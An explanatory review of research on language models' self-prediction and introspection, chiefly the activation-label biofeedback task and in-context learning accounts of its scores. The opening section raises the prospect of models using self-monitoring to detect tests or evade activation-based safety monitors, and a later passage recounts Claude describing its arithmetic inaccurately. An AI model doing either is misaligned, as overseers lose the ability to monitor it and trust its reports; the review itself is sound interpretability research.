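# Self-prediction tasks and in-context learning: can language models' above-chance self-knowledge be explained without introspection?

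## What is a self-prediction task, and what would count as introspection?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one piece at a time. People often ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, how sure they are, what they would do, or how they reached an answer. A self-prediction task tests whether a model answers such questions correctly. The experimenter asks the model for a fact about itself, establishes that fact independently by running the model or reading its internal numbers, and counts how often the model's answer matches.

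Models often score better than guessing on self-prediction tasks. Some researchers read those scores as introspection, meaning roughly that the model gets its answer from its own internal states. Others think many of the scores come from a pattern in the prompt that any competent reader could learn. The dispute matters in practice. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) points out that an introspective model could report its beliefs and goals honestly, but might also get better at working out how people are testing it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that a model able to monitor and adjust its internal activations might evade safety tools that watch them.

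### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. These first vectors, called layer-0 embeddings, don't depend on context, so "bank" gets the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about money. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta often used in this literature, has 32. Each layer revises a token's vector based on the tokens before it, so after a few layers the vector for "bank" differs between the two sentences. The revised vectors are called activations, or hidden states. The model uses the final layer's vector for the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called the sampling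 temperature controls how random the pick is.

The numbers that govern these computations are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they don't change in ordinary use. Fine-tuning is a further, narrower round of training that changes them.

One activation contains thousands of numbers, and researchers often want to reduce it to a single number. To do this, they choose a direction in the space of activations and project the activation onto it by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. For example, projecting a toy activation (2, 1) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. They then compare the result with a threshold to get a label, say 1 above the threshold and 0 below it.

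Directions often come from a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from activations. For example, if people label a few hundred sentences as describing acceptable or unacceptable conduct, a probe trained on the model's activations for those sentences finds a direction that separates the two groups. Another method, principal component analysis, needs no labels and finds the directions along which the activations vary most, whatever those directions mean.

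In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For instance, after twenty film reviews, each followed by a 0 or a 1, a model will usually label the next review in the same way, even though the prompt doesn't explain that 1 means praise. Many self-prediction tasks supply examples of this kind, so it is hard to tell what a good score on them measures.

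### What the model has to predict

In some tasks, the model must predict a label computed from its own activations. Ji-An and colleagues introduced the best-known version, the biofeedback task, in which the prompt shows labeled sentences and the model must label a new one. The experimenter finds the correct label by running the model on the new sentence and projecting its activations onto a chosen direction.

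In other tasks, the model predicts a property of its own answer. For example, Binder and colleagues asked a model to suppose it had to complete the sentence "Early in 1931, the" and to predict the second character of its output. In a separate conversation, they gave the model only the sentence, and it wrote "Kingdom of Nejd", so the correct prediction was "i". They asked for a property because a model could reproduce the whole answer by ignoring "suppose" and completing the sentence. They also forbade the model from writing out reasoning before it predicted.

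Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) formalize this kind of task in *Me, Myself, and π*. The model's policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each next word a after a text s. For any property f, such as the second word of the output, a model is "f-introspective" if it can compute f(π(a|s), s) accurately and directly, without writing the answer out first. They call this policy introspection. Their wider term, mechanistic introspection, also covers facts about the weights and activations, so it includes the biofeedback task.

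A model can also predict, before answering a factual question, whether its answer will be correct. Binder and colleagues treat this as a variant of their own set-up, except that correctness depends on the world as well as the answer, whereas the second character of an answer depends on the answer alone. The model has no direct access to the world, and might therefore do quite well by recognising which kinds of question are hard.

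In all of these tasks, whether a score counts as "above chance" depends on the baseline. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, a predictor that always answers "even" scores 80% without having learned anything about any particular sequence. This is the majority-class baseline, and a score of 75% would fall below it even though it is better than 50%.

### Where a good score can come from

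A model that beats the baseline may be following a pattern in the input. For example, if the labels in a biofeedback prompt come from a direction in the model's activations that separates kind acts from cruel ones, the labels will largely separate them too. A model that learns "1 means kind" will then label new sentences well without accessing the activations that defined the labels.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) showed how closely a model's self-report can follow the visible text. They had four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then say whether their sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered high after a request for a "crazy" sentence and low after a request for a "factual" one, whatever the real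 setting. They were evidently inferring the temperature from the style of the text, and their reports were no more accurate than guessing. The same inference would score well on texts whose style does correlate with temperature.

Stored facts are another source. If a model correctly says "I am GPT-4o", that fact was most likely in its training data or its prompt. Fine-tuning may store less obvious facts, such as a description of the preferences a model has learned to act on. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) calls a self-report faithful if it matches what the model does, and grounded if the process it describes gives rise to the report. The paper reserves "introspection" for reports that are both. A stored self-description can be faithful without being grounded, because the model would keep repeating it even if the process behind its choices changed.

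A third possibility is self-simulation. A model asked for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount" might compute "Fuji" in its middle layers and extract the "u" in later ones, before it produces any output. Binder and colleagues propose this as the likely mechanism behind their results, though they did not look inside the models to confirm it. It would fit their models' failure to beat the baseline on questions about long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review the model would write, since a long output is hard to compute internally in one pass.

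Finally, in monitoring, one process in the model keeps track of another, and the model's report draws on that tracking. Ji-An and colleagues give the example of a person answering a quiz question, where one process finds the answer and a separate one produces the feeling of confidence in it. They also describe a case where monitoring evidently failed. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly by several internal routes, including a mechanism for sums near 92. When asked how it had done the sum, it described intermediate steps that did not match what it had done.

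The four explanations can mix, and accuracy alone does not separate them.

### Privileged access

Philosophers describe human introspection partly in terms of privileged access, meaning access that only the subject has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) uses the example of hunger. You can tell that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while everyone else has to go by your face, your words or a physiological measurement.

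People can introspect less than they suppose. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that outside observers often guessed people's reasons for acting as well as the people themselves did. When observers do as well as the subject, an accurate self-report is not evidence of special access, because both may be relying on common ideas about why people do things. A language model's self-reports should likewise be compared with an outsider's predictions about the model.

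In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) define introspection without reference to an outsider. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. A model's report that its temperature is high can qualify, because the high setting produces odd text, which enters the model's context and leads the model to conclude that the setting is high. They defend this "lightweight" definition by pointing to accounts of human introspection in which people understand themselves with the same methods they use to understand others.

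Song and colleagues object that a causal link between an internal state and an accurate report is not enough for introspection. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes. If he then correctly says that he has a fever, his report is causally linked to his internal state, yet hardly anyone would call it introspection. The objection seems right for the purpose at hand, because a self-report that anyone could have produced from the same evidence offers no advantage over asking somebody else.

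Binder and colleagues do include an outsider in their definition. A model M1 introspects on a fact about itself if M1 reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. In their experiments, M2 learned from examples of M1's behaviour instead, which they assumed to be roughly as good as the training data. (A later section examines whether M1 predicts itself better than M2 does.) Aoki and colleagues' definition of "strict privileged access" uses an outsider with much less information, which sees only the model's input and output texts. A quantity meets this definition if the outsider cannot reliably recover it but the model can, because the model's internal states encode it.

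### Activations are a function of the text

All these definitions face a difficulty that a little notation makes plain. Let x be the whole text a model has processed. With fixed weights, the same text always produces the same activations (leaving aside small rounding differences between machines), so the activations h are a function of the text:

h = f(x)

The experimenter computes the label y from the activations, by projection and threshold, so y = g(h). Substituting the first equation into the second gives

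y = g(f(x))

The label y is therefore also a function of the text x. This holds for every direction at every layer, including directions with no meaning that a person could name.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved a closely related result about BERT, an earlier language model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, a paper on what probes can show. They used the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that no computation on data can increase the information it carries about something else. BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so they cannot carry more information about, say, the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. If no two sentences produce identical activations, the activations carry exactly as much information as the sentence.

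In an ordinary biofeedback task, anyone with the text, the weights, the chosen direction and enough computing power can therefore recover the label. The label is "not recoverable from the input" only for a particular observer, such as one who lacks the weights, has seen few examples, or can do only simple calculations. Ji-An and colleagues claim that accurate prediction in this task requires the model to monitor the activations behind the label. The same equations undercut that claim, because a model could instead learn an approximation to the combined function g(f(x)) from the examples and predict the label as it would any other property of a sentence.

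Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a way to measure what a limited observer can get. Their example is an intercepted message in code. In the classical theory the coded message carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain one, since unlimited computation would break the code. To an analyst who cannot break it, the coded version is useless. Let V stand for the set of prediction methods open to the observer, and let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average error, on a logarithmic scale, that any method in V achieves when it predicts Y from X. The usable information that X gives about Y is then

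I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

where ∅ means that the observer has to predict Y without seeing X. If V contains every possible method, this is the classical quantity and the data-processing inequality holds. If V is limited, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. Limited data has a similar effect: *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), which develops a measure for observers with finite training data, shows that this measure does not obey the inequality either.

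Applied to self-prediction, the theory gives privileged access a modest meaning. A model's layers have already processed the text extensively, so a label that is hard to extract from x may be easy to extract from h. An outsider without the weights would have to repeat that processing or find a substitute for it.

Song and colleagues propose a similar definition, in which introspection is any process that yields information about a model's internal states more reliably than a third party could get it with the same amount of computation or less. A model that reports its temperature is not introspecting if an outsider can judge the temperature just as well from the same sentence, but it is if an outsider would need a probe that takes more computation. Because the definition compares amounts of computation, running the model on faster hardware makes no difference. They also allow for excluding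 trivial internal facts, such as the value of a single neuron.

Whether a model has privileged access to facts about itself depends a good deal on the observer it is compared with. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) discuss models fine-tuned to choose between products according to hidden preference weights. They note that an observer limited to one conversation cannot work out the weights, while one who can put many choices to the model can estimate them statistically. The model therefore has privileged access relative to the first observer but not the second.

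A comparison with a weak observer is also more informative when the observer matches the model than when the model wins. One such observer is a linear classifier that sees only layer-0 embeddings, a form of input-only baseline. If it matches the model's score, the task did not require privileged access. If the model scores higher, the reason may only be that it understands sentences better than a classifier working from context-free word vectors, and a different language model might do just as well. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduces a measure of how much information a representation adds to such a baseline, but even a large gain on that measure could consist of ordinary sentence meaning.

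An experiment can avoid y = g(f(x)) only by changing something other than the text. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and so changes f. An experimenter can also add a vector v to the activations while the model is running, so that h = f(x) + v, and then ask the model whether anything has happened. The same prompt then has different right answers on different trials. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments of this sort, with some success and many failures. Sampling temperature does not follow from the prompt either, but it is applied outside the network and affects the model only through the sampled tokens, which an outsider can also read.

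### Second-order computation

Singh and colleagues require second-order computation for introspection, as well as privileged access. The model's report must come from a representation that is about another of its states, with a content such as "my answer was a guess". They argue that every computation in a language model runs on hidden states, so a task need not involve introspection just because its answer depends on them. For example, a model uses its activations to classify a review as favourable, but nobody considers this introspection about its representation of sentiment.

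They explain the difference with an example from programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory. In some languages, a program can also obtain a description of those values and act on it, which programmers call reflection. A language model always uses its hidden states in the ordinary way, but whether it ever represents them in the reflective way is an open question. Accurate reports cannot settle it. For example, a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of an activation passes a threshold. The rule could detect tampering reliably, and an outsider with only the prompt could not match it, even though nothing in the rule represents the activation as an activation.

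Self-simulation meets this standard's condition of privileged access but not its condition of second-order computation. The model computes the word "Fuji" in the usual way and can then identify its second letter, "u", without representing itself as producing the word.

The weaker definitions suit different aims. Binder and colleagues wanted to rule out training data as the source of a model's self-knowledge, and they say their definition leaves the mechanism unspecified. Song and colleagues wanted to capture what would make self-reports useful, and a reliable report that takes little computation is useful however the model arrives at it. Singh and colleagues address the stronger claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own hidden states. They do not attribute that claim to the researchers whose experiments they re-examine, but they think a phrase like "introspective awareness"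 suggests it.

Nobody yet has a direct test for the extra condition. Singh and colleagues concede this and attribute it partly to disagreement among philosophers about what makes one state a representation of another. In practice, the condition matters only for results that already show privileged access. If an outsider can get the same score from the text, the score isn't evidence of introspection under the strong definition or Song and colleagues' more modest one.

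For results that do pass, Singh and colleagues list evidence that would favour monitoring, though none of it would be conclusive. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Other parts of the model should use it, for example to hedge an answer. It should also track the abnormality itself when the abnormality is separated from its usual cue. To test this in the tripwire case, researchers could make the activation large without tampering, then tamper without making it large, and see which of the two the report follows.

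## How does the biofeedback task work, and how well do models do on it?

The biofeedback task is modeled on neurofeedback, in which people learn to influence their own brain activity by watching a measurement of it. A scanner or electrodes record the activity, and a computer reduces it to a single number, which the person sees on a screen almost at once. In an example from Ji-An and colleagues, the number is a fear score. A volunteer looks at pictures of frightening spiders and tries to change the score by any mental strategy that works, such as imagining lovely spiders.

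Some experiments also ask people to assess themselves. Muñoz-Moldes, Tursic and colleagues, in *Online self-evaluation of fMRI-based neurofeedback performance*, had people regulate activity in a brain region involved in movement, and asked them to predict their own performance and to rate their confidence in the prediction. Ji-An and colleagues' main task, which they call the reporting task, is closer to this kind of self-assessment than to the spider exercise, because the model only has to predict what the measurement will be. (They also ran control tasks, in which the model tries to shift its activations. A later section covers those.)

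### From a sentence to a label

Ji-An and colleagues took 1,200 sentences from ETHICS, a dataset of short descriptions of conduct with human judgements of whether the conduct is acceptable. The sentences they used are first-person statements about everyday behaviour. Singh and colleagues, who later repeated the experiment, give a typical pair in which the narrator tells a crying baby "I loved her" in one sentence and "I hated her" in the other. Ji-An and colleagues used 600 of the sentences to find directions in the model's activations and the other 600 for the task.

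To label a sentence, the researchers run the model on it and record each token's activation at one chosen layer. Because sentences differ in length, they average these vectors to get a single one for the whole sentence. If the sentence has T tokens with activations h₁ to h_T, the average is

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

They then project h̄ onto a chosen direction w and compare the result with a threshold θ:

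a = w · h̄

y = 1 if a is above θ, and 0 otherwise

Ji-An and colleagues set θ at the median of the projections, so half the sentences get a 1 and half get a 0, and always giving the same answer scores about 50%. The label discards much of the information in h̄, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B, and keeps only which side of θ the projection falls on. A version with eight levels instead of two gave similar results.

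### Where the directions come from

One kind of direction comes from logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a probe. The method looks for weights w and a constant b such that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h̄ + b))

is close to 1 for sentences that people judged one way and close to 0 for the rest. The weights w give the direction, here called the moral direction. Ji-An and colleagues fitted a separate one at each layer.

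The human judgements are used only to fit the probe. After that, a sentence's label in the prompt depends on where the model's activation falls, so if the probe misclassifies a sentence, its label contradicts the human judgement.

The other directions are principal components, which are computed without the human judgements. The first is the direction with the greatest variance, and each later one has the greatest variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. Ji-An and colleagues used components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512. The differences between sentences that these capture shrink from large in the early components to very small in the late ones. Six hundred sentences can yield at most 599 components with any variance, so component 512 is near the end of the list.

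### A worked example

In this invented example, an averaged activation has only two entries. The moral direction is (0.8, 0.6), and a principal component points along (−0.6, 0.8).

| Invented sentence | Averaged activation | Projection on moral direction | Label (threshold 0.5) | Projection on component | Label (threshold 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I handed in the wallet I found, with all the cash still inside. | (1.8, 2.6) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
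| I laughed at my neighbour when he slipped on the ice. | (−2.8, 0.4) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| I drove my sister to her exam. | (2.2, 0.4) | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| I lied to my boss. | (−1.2, −3.4) | −3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| I sent my mother flowers with money I had taken from her purse. | (−1.0, 3.0) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| I killed the weeds in grandma's garden. | (1.8, −2.4) | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

For the wallet sentence, the projection on the moral direction is 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 2.6 = 3. The six projections in that column, in order, are −3, −2, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their median is halfway between 0 and 1, so the threshold is 0.5.

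The moral labels mostly match what a person would say, with two exceptions. The flowers sentence describes a theft but gets a 1, and the weeds sentence describes a favour but gets a 0. This might happen if the probe relied too much on words like "flowers" and "killed". If the prompt shows the first five sentences with their moral labels and asks for the label of the weeds sentence, a model that has inferred that 1 means decent behaviour will answer 1, and the experimenter will mark it wrong because the label is 0.

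The component gives the same six sentences a different set of labels, unrelated to morality. In this example, it happens to give a 1 to the three longest sentences.

### The prompt

Ji-An and colleagues lay the prompt out as a conversation. The user's message is always "Say something", and each reply is a sentence from the dataset followed by its score. The researchers, not the model, fill in these replies. They tell the model that each score reflects the activation of its brain while it speaks the sentence, and ask it to work out how the score comes about. After N exchanges, a new sentence appears with the score missing.

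The researchers take the model's answer to be whichever of "0" and "1" it assigns the higher probability as the next token, so random sampling doesn't affect the result. They repeat this with different numbers of examples (N) to see how accuracy changes.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Ji-An and others from the original study, added a precaution in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*. They ran every sequence of sentences twice, swapping all the 0s and 1s the second time. Before the first example, the two versions of the prompt are identical, so the model gives the same answer in both and is right in exactly one. Its average accuracy therefore starts at exactly 50%, and anything above that depends on the labeled examples.

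Xiong and colleagues also computed every sentence's label before they assembled the prompts, so each label describes the activation that the sentence produced in an earlier run. When the same sentence appears after hundreds of others, attention to the earlier text may change its activations somewhat. A model that could read its current activations perfectly would therefore be reading a quantity closely related, but not necessarily identical, to the labeled one.

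### How well models do

In Ji-An and colleagues' main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B predicted the labels better as the number of examples grew, as measured by both accuracy and cross-entropy, which also reflects how much probability the model put on the right label. Accuracy on the moral direction rose quickly, then levelled off above the accuracy on any of the components. The model did better on the early components than on the later ones, and its performance on the early ones was well above chance even though their labels involved no human judgement.

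Meaning and variance don't explain all the differences in accuracy. Accuracy on the same-numbered component varied from layer to layer, and Ji-An and colleagues found that the component's overlap with the moral direction did not explain this variation. They conclude that some other factor also affects how well a model can report a direction.

The general pattern also appeared in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, and when Ji-An and colleagues repeated the experiment with true and false factual statements, happy and sad scenarios, and a dataset about sycophancy, the tendency to side with a user's beliefs against the truth. Singh and colleagues reran the moral version on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B and found scores considerably above chance, although they attribute those scores to patterns in the sentences.

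Xiong and colleagues ran the broadest test, using eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with between 1 billion and 27 billion weights and sequences of up to 500 sentences. They ran 200 trials for each direction at each of five layers, including the swapped versions. Accuracy was substantially higher and improved faster for the moral direction and components 1, 2, 4 and 8 than for components 32, 128 and 512. With Qwen3 4B, they found the same difference on average across five datasets, which also included film reviews, grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and political claims.

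Models of different sizes and families can learn to predict some labels computed from their activations, and they consistently learn labels from high-variance directions more easily.

### The ideal observer

Ji-An and colleagues compared the language models with what they call an ideal observer to see how much room for improvement the models had. The ideal observer is a logistic regression classifier that has full access to the model's activations and learns to predict the label from them. Because the label is a projection compared with a threshold, the classifier can in principle compute it exactly once it has found the right direction. The ideal observer did much better than the language models on the components.

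The models' errors can't be due to missing information, because the activations, by construction, always contain enough to determine the label. Ji-An and colleagues infer that every direction is in principle accessible inside the model, but that the model can report only some of them.

The gap may also arise because even a model that could read all its activations would need the examples to find out which direction the experimenter had chosen. In the invented table, both directions give the same labels to the sentences about the wallet, the boss and the flowers. An observer who had seen only those three could know every activation exactly and still not know how to label the sentence about the neighbour on the ice. The problem is much worse with 4,096 dimensions, because countless directions fit a few hundred labeled sentences perfectly but label the next one differently.

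A comparison is fairer when the observer gets the same examples as the model. Xiong and colleagues did something close to this. They fed the activations from the model's final layer, one sentence at a time, to several simple learning rules, which had to predict each label before seeing it. Some of the rules that learn a linear boundary between the two groups scored higher than the language model. Because these rules had the same examples and used the model's own activations, at least part of the model's shortfall must come from how it learns from examples.

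### What the researchers take the scores to mean

Ji-An and colleagues think the biofeedback task is better than existing methods at separating a process, such as the computation that represents a sentence as moral or immoral, from the monitoring of that process. A probe can show that a feature is present in the activations, but not whether the model can report it. For example, a probe might detect the feature for "sums near 92" that Claude used in its addition problem, even if Claude couldn't report it. Ordinary in-context learning tests what a model can report, but the labels come from outside, such as from human annotators, so researchers can't be sure which internal state a correct answer relates to. The biofeedback task uses a probe to pick out one internal quantity, then tests whether the model can report it.

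Ji-An and colleagues also think the task avoids a weakness of asking models how confident they are. A model's stated confidence may reflect patterns in its training data rather than any monitoring of its own answer. They argue that a model can't produce the biofeedback labels by matching patterns from its training data, because the labels come from its activations. This is a real advantage, because the model can't have memorised the activation values. No text on the internet lists the value of component 8 at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B for a sentence about a stolen wallet.

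They accept that the model may use in-context learning to do the task. They suggest that the mechanisms that find patterns in earlier text could also monitor internal states. In a later paper, Xiong and colleagues use almost the same task and still prompt the model to introspect, but they analyse the results as in-context learning throughout.

Ji-An and colleagues conclude from the pattern of success and failure that models have a "metacognitive space". The directions that a model can report span far fewer dimensions than its full space of activations, so the model can monitor only a small part of its internal activity. They compare this to a finding in neuroscience that animals learn to control a signal through their brain activity more easily when the signal depends on patterns in which their neurons already tend to vary together. Animals and people can also learn to control single neurons,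 but neurofeedback experiments typically last hours or days, which is long enough for connections in the brain to change, whereas the model's weights stay fixed throughout the task.

The number of dimensions in this space is uncertain, because the experiment sampled seven components at each layer and accuracy declined along the list with no natural cut-off between the components a model can report and those it can't. The evidence is much stronger for the general claim that models do well on a few prominent directions and badly on many minor ones than for any particular number of dimensions.

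Whether the scores reflect monitoring at all depends heavily on the components, since a model can get most of the moral labels right just by judging the conduct in the sentence. If the components had no meaning that a reader could pick up, success on them would be harder to explain in this way. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that most of them do lack a clear meaning, because they have little or no overlap with the moral direction. (The overlap of two directions of length 1 is their projection onto each other, which is 1 or −1 if they lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles.)

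A component's small overlap with the moral direction is weak evidence that the component has no meaning. In the invented example, the component is at right angles to the moral direction, since 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, yet it sorts the sentences by length. A real component might vary with a sentence's topic, its tense or the people it mentions. Because the components are at right angles to one another, the squares of their overlaps with any one direction add up to at most 1. Over 512 components, the average square is at most 1/512, which corresponds to an overlap of about 0.04. Most components would therefore overlap little with the moral direction even if every one had a meaning a reader could name.

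The early components capture the largest differences between the sentences, so they are the most likely to have such a meaning, and models learn them best. Component 512 is much less likely to have one, and models do poorly on it. Models would show this pattern if they had a limited ability to monitor their own activations, but also if they could learn only labels that follow some noticeable property of the text.

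## How can a model learn the labels from the examples alone?

Singh and colleagues suggest that a model in the biofeedback task may learn an ordinary classification task from the labeled sentences, such as telling acceptable conduct from unacceptable. The model would still use activations to understand the sentences, but not necessarily the ones used to compute the labels. For example, if the labels came from layer 16 of a Llama model, a Qwen model reading the same prompt could learn that 1 goes with acceptable conduct, even though it never had those activations.

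### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

Labeled examples can help a model even if it learns nothing new from them. After ten film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", a model can tell that the task is to judge sentiment, and can then rely on what it learned in training. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls this task recognition and distinguishes it from task learning, in which the model picks up a new relation between texts and labels, such as "@" for favourable reviews and "#" for unfavourable ones.

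If a model relies on recognition alone, it doesn't matter which label stands beside which text. For a new text x with label y, and K examples,

p(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K)) = p(y | x, {x₁, …, x_K}, {y₁, …, y_K})

The right-hand side keeps the texts and the labels but drops the pairing between them.

A model probably uses both abilities in the biofeedback task. A prompt full of sentences about lying, stealing and helping strangers suggests that the labels have to do with right and wrong, and a handful of pairs can then show whether 1 means right or wrong. Labels from component 32 don't suggest a familiar task, so the model has to find the relevant property among many.

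### Experiments with wrong and meaningless labels

Early evidence suggested that models do little more than recognise tasks. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights on 26 datasets. They put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced the correct labels with random choices from the task's own labels. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The models evidently benefited more from seeing the possible labels than from seeing which text had which label.

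That result doesn't carry over to the biofeedback task, because the labels 0 and 1 don't reveal the task as "positive" and "negative" do. Wei and colleagues (2023) tested misleading and meaningless labels in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They reversed every label in the examples, so favourable reviews were labelled "negative", but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that learned the reversal would score below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models mostly kept answering as before. When they replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", large models lost little accuracy and small ones lost much more.

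Wei and colleagues also compared Google's PaLM models with versions that had further training in following instructions. Most of the models in the biofeedback studies have had this kind of training too. The instruction-tuned versions were worse at following reversed labels but better at learning what the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar" stood for. On the meaningless labels, the smallest instruction-tuned model scored 9.6 points higher than the PaLM model of the same size.

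Another of their experiments closely resembles the biofeedback task. Each example was a list of 16 random whole numbers, labeled by whether a hidden weighted sum of those numbers was above or below a threshold. After 16 examples of each label, the largest model in OpenAI's Codex family beat guessing by 19 points, and the smaller ones by no more than 9. Biofeedback labels also come from a weighted sum and a threshold, but the model sees a sentence instead of the numbers. Large models can therefore partly learn an arbitrary linear rule that has nothing to do with their own states.

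Pan and colleagues separated recognition from learning on 16 datasets, using models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. They compared correct labels with random labels, which allow only recognition, and with abstract symbols such as digits, which require learning. They found that models associate "0" with negative judgements, so they reassigned the symbols for every prompt. Scores with random labels stayed flat as models grew and examples increased. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. Scores with abstract labels rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct natural ones.

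Pan and colleagues caution that a model might do well on abstract labels by matching them to a concept it already has, which they think may be an advanced form of recognition. A model would be doing this if it matched the label 1 to "decent" in a biofeedback prompt.

### What later experiments changed

The models in those experiments are now old, and newer small models don't ignore reversed labels in the same way. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, including the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. After eight correctly labeled examples, that model classified 92.5% of sentences from film reviews correctly. After eight reversed examples, it scored 47.4%. The examples clearly affected its answers, but it didn't learn the reversal, which would have brought its accuracy close to zero. (The paper also reports that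 models "override" the usual meaning of the labels exactly 0% of the time. This figure is uninformative, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible.)

Giving models more than eight examples doesn't remove the difficulty. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models usually still did significantly worse with reversed labels than with normal ones at the largest number of examples tested for each model and task. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that models have severe difficulty with reversed labels when they have only the prompt to learn from, and do much better after fine-tuning.

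The biofeedback task should be easier than learning reversed labels, since 0 and 1 have no strong meaning for the model to unlearn. Wei and colleagues found that models almost always did better with meaningless labels than with reversed ones. What a model already knows still affects what it can learn. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu and Dutta (2025) studied Pythia models at different stages of training and concluded that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but is not an independent symbolic algorithm. If that is right, labels should be easier to learn when they follow a familiar concept than when they follow an arbitrary direction.

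### Circuits for in-context learning

Language models pass information between tokens through components called attention heads. One well-studied kind, the induction head, finds earlier occurrences of the current token and copies information from the tokens that followed them. In Ji-An and colleagues' prompt, every label follows the same marker, "[Score:", so an induction head at the final marker can find the earlier 0s and 1s. To choose between them, the model also has to compare the new sentence with the earlier ones.

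Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found largely separate sets of heads for recognition and learning in Llama3-8B. They use "recognition" more narrowly than Pan and colleagues do, to mean only finding the set of possible labels. When they disabled the 3% of heads most involved in recognition, the share of answers that were possible labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the 3% most involved in learning reduced accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still possible labels. Induction heads overlapped mainly with the recognition heads.

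Yang and colleagues then replaced the labels in the examples with arbitrary tokens such as 0 and 1. Disabling the recognition heads now made little difference, while disabling the learning heads did about as much harm as before. Pan and colleagues had found that small models barely improve when given more examples with abstract labels, but Yang and colleagues' result suggests that a newer model with 8 billion weights has a mechanism for learning them. The biofeedback task also uses 0 and 1 as labels.

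In tiny networks, recognition and learning can arise from different circuits. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer networks to continue sequences from Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. A network trained on few chains memorised them. Given a new sequence, it combined information from across the sequence to identify the chain, then retrieved that chain's probabilities. A network trained on many chains instead formed an induction head, which found earlier occurrences of the current state and counted which states had followed.

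A network can identify a memorised chain from a shorter sequence than it needs to estimate the chain's probabilities from scratch, but this method fails on unfamiliar chains. This difference might explain why models learn the moral labels from few examples and need more for the components, although these networks are far simpler than a language model.

### The score to expect

The accuracy that a model can reach by following the text depends on how closely the labels follow it. Suppose a label matches some property of the text, such as whether the conduct is decent, in a share a of cases. Suppose also that the model judges this property correctly with probability s, independently of the mismatches. The model's answer is right if the label matches and the judgement is correct. It is also right if the label doesn't match and the judgement is wrong, because the two errors cancel. So

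expected score = a·s + (1 − a)(1 − s)

If a and s are both 0.9, the expected score is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If a is 0.5, the score is 0.5·s + 0.5·(1 − s) = 0.5, whatever the value of s. The formula can also take the form

expected score = 0.5 + 2(a − 0.5)(s − 0.5)

which shows that skill at reading the text pays off only to the extent that the labels follow it. For example, if s stays at 0.9 but a falls to 0.7, the score drops to 0.66.

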